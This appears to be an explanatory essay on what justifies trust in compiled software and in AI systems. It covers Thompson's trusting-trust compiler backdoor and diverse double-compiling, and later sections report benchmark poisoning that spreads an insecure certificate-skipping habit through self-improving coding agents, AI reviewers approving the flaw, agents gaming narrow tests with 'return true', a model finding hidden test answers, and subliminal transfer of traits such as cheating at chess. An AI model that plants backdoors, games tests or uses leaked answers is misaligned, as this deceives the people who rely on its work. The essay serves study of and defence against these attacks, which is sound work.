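# Verified translation or inspection: what can justify trust in AI systems

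## Why people trust programs they never read

Programmers write *source code*, the text of a program in a language that people can read. A *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Almost nobody, programmers included, reads the binaries they run. People trust a binary because the compiler has a good record, outsiders can rebuild the same binary from the same source, the program passes its tests, or the program's authors have earned some confidence.

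The same question now comes up for AI systems. AI models write a large share of new software, often without anyone reading the result, and the models themselves consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. Some engineers see nothing new in this, since nobody reads machine code either. How good that argument is depends on what trust in ordinary software is based on. It could be based on *verified translation*, a translation step with a proof or check that its output means the same as its input, or on *inspection*, examining the finished artefact by reading it or analysing its internals.

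### One line of C

A small example in Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes the translation visible. A function named `adder2` takes a whole number `a` and gives back a number larger by two. Its one working line, in the programming language C, is `return a + 2;`. The compiler gcc turns the addition into two machine instructions:

```
address   bytes      instruction
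40052d    8b 45 fc   mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax
400530    83 c0 02   add $0x2,%eax
```

The middle column shows the bytes the machine stores, in base 16. The right-hand column is assembly, a text form of the same instructions. The `mov` instruction copies `a` from memory into a register, a storage slot inside the processor, and the `add` instruction adds 2 to it. The final byte, `02`, is the 2 from the source line. Five more instructions prepare the function and return from it, bringing `adder2` to seven instructions and fifteen bytes.

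The compiler shares this work with other programs. The course notes *COMS 4995 Advanced Systems Programming* explain that gcc first translates C into assembly, then calls an assembler to encode the assembly as machine code. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe the next step, in which a linker joins the program's separate files and adds code from shared libraries. These steps form a *translation chain* from the code people can read to the code the machine runs.

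The textbook's example is easy to follow because the compiler's optimisation was off. With optimisation on, it is much harder to match instructions to source lines. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) shows a function that adds two integers, compiled for an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. The compiled code has no `add` instruction. The compiler used `lea`, an instruction for calculating memory addresses, because it can put the sum of two registers into a third. In a companion post, *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025), four very different ways of writing an addition, including a loop and a function that calls itself, all compiled to the same single instruction, so nobody reading that instruction can tell which of the four the programmer wrote.

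### Why reading binaries does not scale

Specialists do read binaries, a practice called reverse engineering, but it is slow. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes a real request from the owner of a critical project. The owner wanted assurance, in less than a week, that several connected business applications contained no vulnerabilities, malware or backdoors (hidden behaviour planted on purpose). The report estimates that a full assessment of that size typically takes several experts more than a year and still comes nowhere near a guarantee.

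That estimate comes from people who argue for more public investment in analysis tools, but the agencies that depend on such software describe the problem in similar terms. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other government bodies, concludes that manufacturers build software much faster than they can understand it. A 2026 NASA report with the same title applies this finding to NASA's own missions. AI is making compiled programs easier to read. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a binary, though in a case like Godbolt's four additions, no one can get more than a plausible reconstruction.

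### What people rely on instead

Trust in compilers took decades to build. In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) recalls that early compilers had bugs, especially when they optimised, and that assembly was the "court of last resort" when a program misbehaved. Programmers stopped checking the assembly once compilers had become reliable and languages had standards. Today, Loukides writes, a surprising result is more likely to mean that the programmer has misunderstood the language than that the compiler has made an error. A few compilers, such as CompCert, also come with a mathematical proof of correctness.

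A compiler's guarantee is narrow, though. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits says a compiler's single job is to change a program's form while preserving its meaning. It therefore preserves the programmer's mistakes too.

Reproducible builds give a different kind of assurance. Anyone can compile the same source and get the same binary, bit for bit, so an outsider can catch a supplier whose binary does not come from the published source. This also doesn't show whether the source is any good.

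Tests check a program's behaviour directly. A computer can test `adder2` on every possible input in seconds, because the function takes one 32-bit number and so has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. A function that adds two such numbers has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. Ghormley and colleagues point out that nearly all real software has more possible states than the universe has atoms, so testers can only sample them. Software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's engine software detected the standard emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running.

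Much of today's confidence in unread programs rests on trust in the supplier. Vendors digitally sign their binaries, which shows that nobody has changed a file since the holder of a certain key signed it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders broke into the company's build process and swapped a source file for a malicious version during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the result. Ghormley and colleagues use the case to show how little people can learn about a program's behaviour from its signature. The case also shows the limits of reading source code, since the company's own copy would have looked clean. Even so, according to CISA, operators of critical systems rely on vendors' statements about how they develop software, lists of a product's components and monitoring after installation.

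Two terms help in judging these grounds for trust. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "Return `a` plus two" is not precise enough, because for the two largest signed 32-bit inputs the sum does not fit into 32 bits, and C leaves the outcome undefined. In Python, the same line would return a larger number. Nobody can call either result right or wrong until someone decides what should happen for those inputs.

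The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct and honest for the guarantee to hold, but that the guarantee does not check. Someone who has read and approved the source of `adder2`, which does one addition, still depends on the compiler, the assembler, the linker, the operating system and the processor. Compilers alone run to millions of lines (Zhang, Zhao and Xia, 2024, *Introducing Compiler Semantics into Large Language Models as Programming Language Translators*). In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source is clean.

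### How people make a neural network

A neural network computes its output from its input by simple arithmetic, repeated many times. What the arithmetic yields depends on a large set of fixed numbers, the *weights*. The smallest building block, a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. With two inputs the formula is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

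If the weights are 0.8 and −1.5 and the inputs are 2 and 1, the output is 0.1. The numbers a network computes this way as it processes an input are called its *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, have billions of weights or more.

Developers set a network's weights by *training* rather than by typing them in. They collect data, which for a language model is mostly text, and write code that fixes the architecture, meaning how many units the network has and how they connect. The code starts from random weights, runs an example through the network and measures the error L, the distance between the network's output and the target output. It then shifts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. For a language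 model, the target is at first the next piece of text. In later stages, the code rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. After a very large number of such steps, the developers save the weights to a file. Serving software loads that file, often adds the operator's instructions to a user's text, runs the text through the network and picks words from its output.

The training code and the serving software are ordinary programs with source code, but the weights have no source in that sense. The byte `02` in `adder2` comes from a character that a programmer typed, whereas a weight of 0.8 is the sum of many small shifts from many examples, and its effect depends on the other weights around it. The training recipe (the data, the code and the settings) describes how someone produced the weights, but not what they do.

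Engineers such as Andrej Karpathy have nevertheless compared training a neural network to compiling a program. His essay *Software 2.0* (2017) treats the dataset and the architecture as the source code and the finished network as the binary. It also concedes that it is very hard to tell how such a network works.

### The AI as translator

The argument from analogy comes in two forms, and people often switch between them. In one, the AI takes the place of the compiler. A programmer describes what a program should do, a model writes the code, and the programmer doesn't need to read it, just as a C programmer doesn't need to read machine instructions. The engineer at Trail of Bits heard several people make this case at an industry meeting in New York. They said that programmers once resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly, and that the same thing is happening now with language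 models.

In a slightly different version of the argument that circulates online, compilers came to write better assembly than nearly any human, so people stopped writing it, and ordinary programming will go the same way. The essay *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* mostly accepts this but corrects the history. Skilled programmers can still often beat the compiler on a particular stretch of code. They avoid writing assembly because hand-written and machine-generated assembly are hard to mix.

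At least one company already works as though the argument holds. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. The programmer Simon Willison, who had seen the team give a demonstration, places it at a level of AI adoption where no human even looks at the code (Willison, 2026). The team still tests the software rather than simply trusting the model. Its coding agents had learned to pass narrow tests by writing `return true`, so the team moved to scenarios, which are whole user stories that it often keeps outside the codebase, where an agent cannot rewrite them to suit its code. A language model judges the runs, and the team estimates what fraction of them would satisfy a user.

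The translator form needs these premises:

1. The request is precise enough to settle what the program should do. A compiler gets this from its input, because a programming language exists to remove ambiguity.
2. The AI preserves meaning, so that the code does what the request asks and nothing else that matters.
3. The translation is repeatable. *I still care about the code*, an essay on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, lists structured input and repeatable, predictable output as what makes a compiler a compiler.
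4. The AI has earned trust as a translator, through testing, long use or proof, to the point where nobody has to check each piece of output.

### The AI as binary

In the other form the AI is the thing that nobody reads. People accept a binary because they know how it came about: they can see the source, they trust the compiler, and perhaps someone has repeated the build. If training is a kind of compiling, people could accept a network on the same terms, through its data, its training code and a record of the training run. Karpathy drew the comparison to describe a change in how people program and did not offer it as a reason for trust. As a reason for trust, it needs premises of its own:

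1. The recipe does the work of source code: someone who studies the data, the architecture and the training code can learn from them what the network will do.
2. Training carries the content of the recipe over into the weights, as a compiler carries over the meaning of a program, and adds nothing of its own.
3. The recipe on show is the one that produced these weights, and the serving software runs these weights and no others.

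One product can combine the two forms. StrongDM's *Techniques* describes treating AI-written code like a model snapshot, as "opaque weights" whose correctness the team infers only from outward behaviour. The AI is the translator, its code has the status of a binary, and tests are the main remaining reason to trust that code.

### Four questions

Whether the object is a compiler, a signed binary or a set of weights, four questions bring out how much a ground for trust supports:

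- What is the standard for the result? It may be a specification, the source code, a second copy or somebody's expectation.
- Who or what compares the result with that standard?
- What is in the trusted base?
- Which faults escape?

Suppose someone tests `adder2` on all 4.3 billion inputs. The standard is the specification "`a` plus two", along with a decision about what to return for the two largest inputs. A test program compares the outputs with this standard, so the trusted base includes that program and the machine it runs on. The test misses anything the program does not observe, so a version that returned every sum correctly and also copied a file to a stranger's server would pass. Now suppose nobody tests the function, but a compiler with a proof of correctness translates it. The standard is then the source line, and the proof rules out a compiler that adds the file copying. But if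 the programmer typed `a + 3` by mistake, the binary will add three.

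## Thompson's compiler and the check by a second compiler

The compiler is part of the trusted base of almost every program. Most people who worry about it worry about mistakes, but someone can also tamper with it deliberately. The altered compiler can translate `adder2` and nearly every other program correctly, and still add a backdoor to one particular program whose source is clean.

The idea came out of a security review of Multics, an operating system whose users shared one large computer. Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, carried out the review in 1972 and 1973. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) pointed out that an intruder could plant a "trap door" (a backdoor) in the system's compiler for the language PL/I. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so programmers used it to compile its own next version, and the trap door could copy itself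 into each new version. The report gives this only a few lines, according to the history site Multicians. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) judged that showing how malicious software could subvert the system's protection had mattered considerably more than any single flaw they found.

Ken Thompson read about the idea in an Air Force document and built it. He described the result in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), develops the attack in three stages.

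### Three stages

The first stage is an old student exercise: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This looks impossible, because a program that contained its own full text would have to contain the text of that text, and so on. The trick is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with the stored text when printing. The programmer Russ Cox gives a one-line example in Python in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023):

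```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores a string called `s`. The second half prints that string, with a quoted copy of the same string in place of `%r`. The doubled `%%` prints as a single `%`. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can easily write one, and each can carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest.

In the second stage, a compiler keeps a fact that its source no longer contains. C programmers write unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter, so `\n` stands for a new line. Suppose they want to add `\v` for the vertical tab, whose character number is 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, and the natural line to add to it defines `\v` as `\v`. The existing compiler rejects that line, because it doesn't know `\v` yet. So the programmers first write the number, compile the compiler and install the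 result. The new binary accepts `\v`, and they can now replace the number. In simplified form, the two versions in Thompson's figures are:

```
if(c == 'v') return(11);      for the first compilation
if(c == 'v') return('\v');    from then on
```

The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every compiler binary built from that source still contains it because the previous binary supplies it.

The third stage replaces the 11 with a backdoor. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that when the compiler recognized a certain pattern in `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second pattern that matched the compiler itself. When the compiler found that pattern, it inserted both pieces of malicious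 code. The inserted code has to contain a copy of itself, so Thompson used the technique from the first stage. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and restored the original source. From then on, the compiler put the backdoor in `login` and the malicious code in every new version of itself, even though the source of both programs was clean.

An attack in which a tool plants a backdoor in what it produces, including later versions of itself, is now called a *trusting-trust attack*. Someone could read every line of both programs' source without error and find nothing. Recompiling everything from source doesn't help either, because the compiler inserts the backdoor as it compiles.

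The backdoor is in the binary, but people read binaries with a disassembler, a program that turns machine instructions into assembly, and a compiler produced the disassembler too. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson's compiler also tampered with the disassembler so that it hid the malicious code. Thompson said he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

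### Running the original code

In March 2023 Thompson told a conference audience that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox then asked for it and received 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. He dated them to between June 1974 and June 1975 and ran them in a simulator of Unix from that time.

The code only looks at each line of source as the compiler reads it in, whereas Cox had imagined an intricate analysis deep inside the compiler. When it finds the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, where `login` encrypts the typed password, it adds a few statements that let in anyone who types `codenih`. It recognizes the compiler's own source by a handful of equally distinctive lines. The code also switches itself off when a user asks to see the source text after this first step, so the additions don't show up there.

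The honest compiler was 10,724 bytes and the malicious one was 12,918. Cox installed the malicious one, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system administrator with the password `codenih`.

Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. The accounts Cox collected agree that the group noticed something, because the compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, and that they eventually ended up with a clean one. This corrects Wheeler's statement that nobody ever detected the attack. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. Either way, a bug in the attack gave it away. The surviving code has no part that deals with a disassembler, so the detail about the disassembler rests on later accounts.

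The same attack works on current compilers. Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler that makes a "hello, world" program print "backdoored!" and that survives a rebuild from clean source. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, had already built a similar attack on the Go compiler. Such attacks are fragile because they stop spreading if a programmer happens to rewrite the line they match. But an attacker can guard against this by matching many patterns, as David A. Wheeler noted in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the 2005 paper that preceded his dissertation.

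### Diverse double-compiling

In a very short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer outlined a way to catch the attack. Wheeler named the method *diverse double-compiling*, worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s the source it supposedly came from, and T a second compiler of independent origin. In the simplest case, where the makers of A used the compiler to compile itself, the check runs as follows:

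1. Compile s with A and see whether the result is A again. This is a preliminary test of whether the tester has the build conditions under control. Thompson's compiler would pass it.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B and A will contain quite different instructions, because compilers translate the same source differently. For an addition, one may use `add` and another `lea`. If both binaries are faithful translations of s, though, they behave the same. Since s is the source code of a compiler, this means that they produce the same binary from the same source. The next step is to compile s with each of them. A produces A, as the first step confirmed, and B produces C. If nothing is wrong, C and A must be identical.

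Suppose instead that A contains Thompson's backdoor. The backdoor isn't in the source s, and A wasn't used to make B. So B does only what s describes, C has no backdoor, and the comparison shows a mismatch. With the compilers in Cox's simulator, comparing lengths would be enough to show the mismatch.

The two compilers produce different binaries in the first compilation, but the two programs that perform the second compilation are both translations of s. Several commenters overlooked this when the security expert Bruce Schneier explained the argument on his blog, Schneier on Security, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006). They objected that two different compilers never produce the same binary.

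Wheeler also proved the argument formally. One proof shows that if C equals A and the assumptions hold, then A corresponds exactly to s, and another shows that an honest compiler built under normal conditions will always pass. A theorem-proving program found the proofs, and Wheeler verified them with a separate *proof checker*, a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The proofs also cover compilers built by a different or older compiler. In that case the tester uses T to compile the parent compiler's source, then uses the result to compile s.

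### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. Binaries C and A did not match. After a long search, he found two harmless causes. A bug in how tcc converted certain numbers made it choose unnecessarily long forms of some instructions. Tcc also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots without setting the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there. After he worked around both problems, the binaries were identical.

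To test whether the check could detect an attack, he took two small Lisp compilers written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one containing a trusting-trust attack. The malicious compiler compiled an ordinary factorial program correctly and reproduced itself from the clean source. The result of the double compilation matched the correct compiler and differed from the malicious one. The difference also made the attack easy to identify, because the extra code dealt with a login program, and a compiler has no reason to treat login programs specially.

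The hardest case was the C compiler in GCC, which Wheeler checked with a compiler from Intel. He had hoped to test the binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but its developers had not recorded enough about how they built it. He therefore compiled and tested his own copy of GCC 3.0.4. The test failed at first because GCC's build scripts copied one library from an earlier round of compilation instead of recompiling it as the manual described. With the scripts corrected, the result matched bit for bit. The method can therefore work on an industrial compiler, though this test did not verify any copy of GCC that people were using.

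In all this work, the only mismatch caused by malicious code was the one Wheeler had arranged. A mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, and finding out which can take a long time. A match is much stronger evidence, because two large binaries are very unlikely to be identical by chance.

### What a match depends on

The compiler under test has to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same bits from the same source. Many compilers write the time or the name of a directory into their output, which spoils the comparison. Two of Cox's malicious compilers differed at first only because one contained the file name `ccevil.c` and the other `cc.c`.

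The second compiler must also interpret s as its authors intended, which is easier when the language has a published standard and s keeps to it. The argument relies on s specifying the compiler's behaviour so precisely that two independent translations of s give the same output. An English request to a language model is rarely that precise, so a mismatch between two models' programs would not show that either model had done anything wrong.

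Schneier on Security stresses how little the check requires of T. T can be very slow and can produce slow code, because it only has to compile one program. It can even be malicious, because the check misses the attack only if T plants the same code as A in the result. This is hard for an attacker to arrange, since the defender can choose T later, use several compilers in turn, or write one and keep it secret. Skrimstad ran the check with three starting compilers at once, which makes it possible to tell which of them planted the backdoor. With only two, a mismatch doesn't show which one did.

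Wheeler also assumes that the other programs used in the build, and the program that compares the results, do not interfere. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) exploited this assumption in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*. They targeted `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries and never touches source code. The Linux distribution NixOS builds itself from a small set of ready-made binaries, called a seed. By default, it runs `strip` on every program it compiles, including new copies of `strip`.

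The researchers replaced the `strip` in the seed with one that attaches extra code to the binaries it processes. A freshly compiled `strip` also receives this code and does the same in the next round. The researchers then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. Of the 3,791 programs in it that a user can start from the command line, all carried the extra code except Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. Every package still built, and the system passed all its functional tests. The extra code only printed a message, but it could have stolen passwords.

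Malka and colleagues argue that double-compiling the C compiler would not reveal this, because the same `strip` alters the binaries on both sides of the comparison in the same way. A reproducible build that starts from the same seed has the same weakness. This criticism is fair when the tester replaces only the compiler. Wheeler had suggested a wider form of the check, in which "the compiler" includes the assembler, the linker or even all the software on the machine, and the tester rebuilds all of it in an independent environment. That would expose the altered `strip`, but the tester would have to collect, rebuild and read far more source code.

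Somebody does have to read the source, because a match doesn't show whether it is any good. If s contains a backdoor, then A and C both contain it and still match. Honest mistakes can also go undetected. The number bug in tcc was in its source, and Wheeler points out that the check would have reported a match despite the bug if an accurate compiler had built the binary under test.

Reviewers can also miss an attack by skipping a release. An attacker could insert malicious code into the source of one release of a compiler and remove it from the next. If the maintainers compile the second release with the first, the second binary can still contain the attack although its source is clean. Wheeler therefore advises running the check on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

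### Thompson's moral

Thompson ended his lecture with the moral "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this means nobody can trust any code, since even a programmer who writes her own compiler runs it on a processor that contains someone else's microcode. The lecture's subtitle is more practical, suggesting that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust a statement that it contains no hidden code.

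Wheeler replies that one can trust a compiler without having written it or relying on its maker alone. According to Schneier on Security, at least one of the two compilers has to be trustworthy, but nobody needs to know in advance which one, so the second compiler does not need a third to verify it. Cox likewise argues that if the two results agree, either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor, and the latter is much less likely when they come from unrelated sources. Wheeler compares the outcome to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, since in most cases nobody can prove that T is clean. Using more compilers strengthens the case but never makes it complete.

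Wheeler seems to be right on this point, and Thompson's moral is too strong. Thompson's claim that no amount of source-level checking will protect people from untrusted code holds up better. Diverse double-compiling doesn't contradict that claim, because it compares binaries. It does make reading the source worthwhile again, since a reviewer who has seen a match knows that the binary follows the source.

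Checking gets harder at lower levels of the system, as Thompson predicted. Wheeler thinks the check could in principle extend to computer chips. But two chips of the same design have small physical differences, so there is no simple test of whether they are "identical", and manufacturers often withhold the details a tester would need, even from the chips' designers.

The method works for ordinary software, but few people use it. Cox remarks that hardly anyone checks whether binaries match their source, even for open-source systems, and that programmers routinely download and run strangers' code that nobody has read. He concludes that an attacker today has much easier options than Thompson's attack.

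## Thompson's attack tried on AI agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. When a coding agent works on its own code, each version helps to write the next, much as a compiler compiles its own successor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes a large part of its own later versions, though people review the code. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite themselves automatically over many generations.

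In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether someone could contaminate such an agent without touching its code. In their experiments, the agent and its model start out clean, and the attacker controls only the *benchmark*, the set of scored tasks on which the agent measures and improves itself. An attacker could, for example, publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a known one.

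### Three agents and one bad habit

Roesner and Kohno tested three research systems. In all three the model's weights stay fixed, and only the instructions and tools around the model change.

- The Darwin Gödel Machine attempts the benchmark, studies the record of its attempts, proposes a change to itself and then writes that change, sometimes as a new tool. It keeps a family tree of versions and mostly continues from the high scorers.
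- SICA, short for Self-Improving Coding Agent, always continues from its best version so far. In these experiments it changed mainly the instructions it gives itself. Three AI reviewers look at every proposed change.
- Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that does the tasks and another that edits the first one's instructions.

The poisoned tasks asked for code that reads web pages over an encrypted connection, but only code that skipped the usual certificate check could read the pages on the test servers. Without this check, a program can't tell the real server from an impostor who intercepts the traffic. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to skip it on an internal test machine, but skipping it habitually is dangerous.

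After several generations, the researchers gave the evolved agents ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks used ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, so none required the flaw. The table shows, for each run, how many of the 30 solutions contained it.

| Agent | Model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not run |
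| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | not run |

SICA and Hyperagents picked up the habit within three generations in the runs where the researchers report when this happened. Some of the new instructions were quite careful. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, SICA told itself to provide a way to switch the check off "when needed", but then switched it off in every solution. The flaw also appeared when the connection was a small part of a larger task, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. On five tasks of this kind, the contaminated agents wrote the flaw into at least 10 of 15 solutions, and the original agents never did.

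The Darwin Gödel Machine was much harder to contaminate. Its makers had prompted it to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, so that it wouldn't tailor itself to a benchmark. In preliminary trials with this prompt, it never built the kind of code-writing tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno then rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Even then, the attack worked with only one of three models. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that wrote flawed code but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that left the check on unless someone asked otherwise.

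Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack on this system but not at all on the other two, so a capable model is not enough protection. The prompt probably matters a great deal, but the researchers changed systems and models together and did not isolate the cause. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Other flaws spread less reliably. One that lets an attacker forge data appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system. Another, unsafe loading of configuration files, appeared in 9 to 30 of 30, though in a milder form on two of the systems. A real backdoor, a hidden switch that makes a program hand over all its records, mostly failed to spread. SICA and Hyperagents never adopted it, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine wrote it into 12 of 30 solutions in one run and none in the others. So the attack seems better at spreading flaws the model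 has already learned from ordinary code than at planting something the attacker designed.

### What the reviewers did, and what later generations kept

SICA's three reviewers let the change through. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed making it "universal and unconditional" and objected only to complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the new rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to restrict it. The reviewers only asked it to simplify the wording, and the unrestricted rule stayed. In practice they judged each change by the benchmark score, which the flaw raised.

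Roesner and Kohno also added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the rule applied only to a test environment, and the resulting agent put the flaw in half of its solutions. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were safe. A dedicated security reviewer helped in this one small trial, but the benchmark can influence it too.

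The researchers then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other tasks. Clean tasks of the same kind made almost no difference, and the agents still wrote the flaw in 28 to 30 of 30 solutions. A public benchmark that scores code for security did no better (27 to 30 of 30), even though the researchers had added a task about certificates. Nothing in that task indicated that the connection was encrypted, so the agents often solved it without writing the flaw, and there was little selection against it.

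Only a benchmark built to undo this particular flaw worked. It brought the Darwin Gödel Machine down to 8 of 30, and Hyperagents and SICA to zero. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction, while SICA kept a restricted version of it. A defender would have to know what the flaw was before building such a benchmark.

The attack is a proof of concept on research systems that, as far as the researchers know, nobody uses to produce working software. Every task in the poisoned benchmark pushed towards the flaw. It is not known whether a few such tasks hidden among many clean ones would be enough. An ordinary code scanner would find this flaw easily.

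### Step by step against Thompson

Thompson had to alter the compiler once, whereas here the attacker alters only the tests. This is the more worrying difference because people tend to think of tests as part of the check. For an agent that improves itself on a benchmark, the trusted base includes the benchmark, the people who wrote it and the way it is packaged. In early trials, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and model answers in the version history that came with the tasks, and the researchers had to close the leak.

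Thompson's backdoor survived only in the binary, but the instruction planted in a coding agent is written in English or Python in the agent's own files, so anyone who opens the right file can read it.

The planted code also persists differently than in Thompson's attack, where the compiler reinserted it. Each generation of agents starts as an edited copy of an earlier one, so the bad line stays until an edit removes it. Once a person deletes it, it can return only if the agent encounters the poisoned tasks again. The model's weights haven't changed, so restoring the original instructions gives a clean agent.

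Success is also less certain than it was for Thompson, because it depends on the model, the agent's prompt and chance.

Diverse double-compiling helps little here, because even two runs with the same model and the same poisoned tasks produced different tools with different names. Inspection is much more promising than it was for Thompson's compiler, provided somebody reads the files and asks about security.

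### When one model writes the training data for the next

Reading the files no longer helps if the contamination gets into the weights. It could get there through *distillation*, in which developers train a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this as one of the field's most widely used techniques for passing abilities from one generation of models to the next and for making smaller models. Distillation adds a link to the translation chain, because the older model writes the data and training turns that data into new weights.

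OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless verbal habit that grew over several generations of the company's models. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The main cause was that the reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin".

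The habit also spread to answers without the personality. According to OpenAI, reusing model-written answers as training data then helped to reinforce it. The company found many mentions of goblins in such data for GPT-5.5, which used the word more often than GPT-5.4 even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not measure how much the reused answers contributed, but it could find the ones that mentioned goblins because the word is easy to search for.

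In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no sign of it, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. In their basic experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered the answers and used the lists to train a student model, a fresh copy of the same original model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named owls more often than before. Schneier (2025), in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*, quoted their summary and called for serious research into the integrity of AI systems.

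*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that in versions of the experiment with cats, the student has produced answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can pass to the student in the same way, and that traits can also pass through computer code or written-out reasoning.

They also offered a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise: a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. A simplified version of the mathematics is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and training has since shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For some input x, let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes.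 The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about Jd. One training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, with η the step size as before. Multiplying s by d shows whether the two point the same way:

d·s = η|Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot take the student away from the teacher, whether the input is a question about owls, a list of numbers or anything else. If the student starts from other weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer approximately Jd, and the argument fails. The argument also covers only small changes and gives no estimate of the effect's strength.

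Subliminal learning is a serious problem for the idea that people can accept a network because they know how it was trained. Someone could read every number in the student's training data, check the training code and replay the training run, and still not discover that the student prefers owls. Like the meaning of `\v` in Thompson's compiler, the preference comes from the previous generation rather than from anything a reader can see.

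### More than owls

A liking for owls is a simple trait, which a one-line prompt can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, they trained students on lists of numbers produced by a teacher that always cheated at a computer chess game. These students cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students of a teacher without the cheating habit cheated no more than the original.

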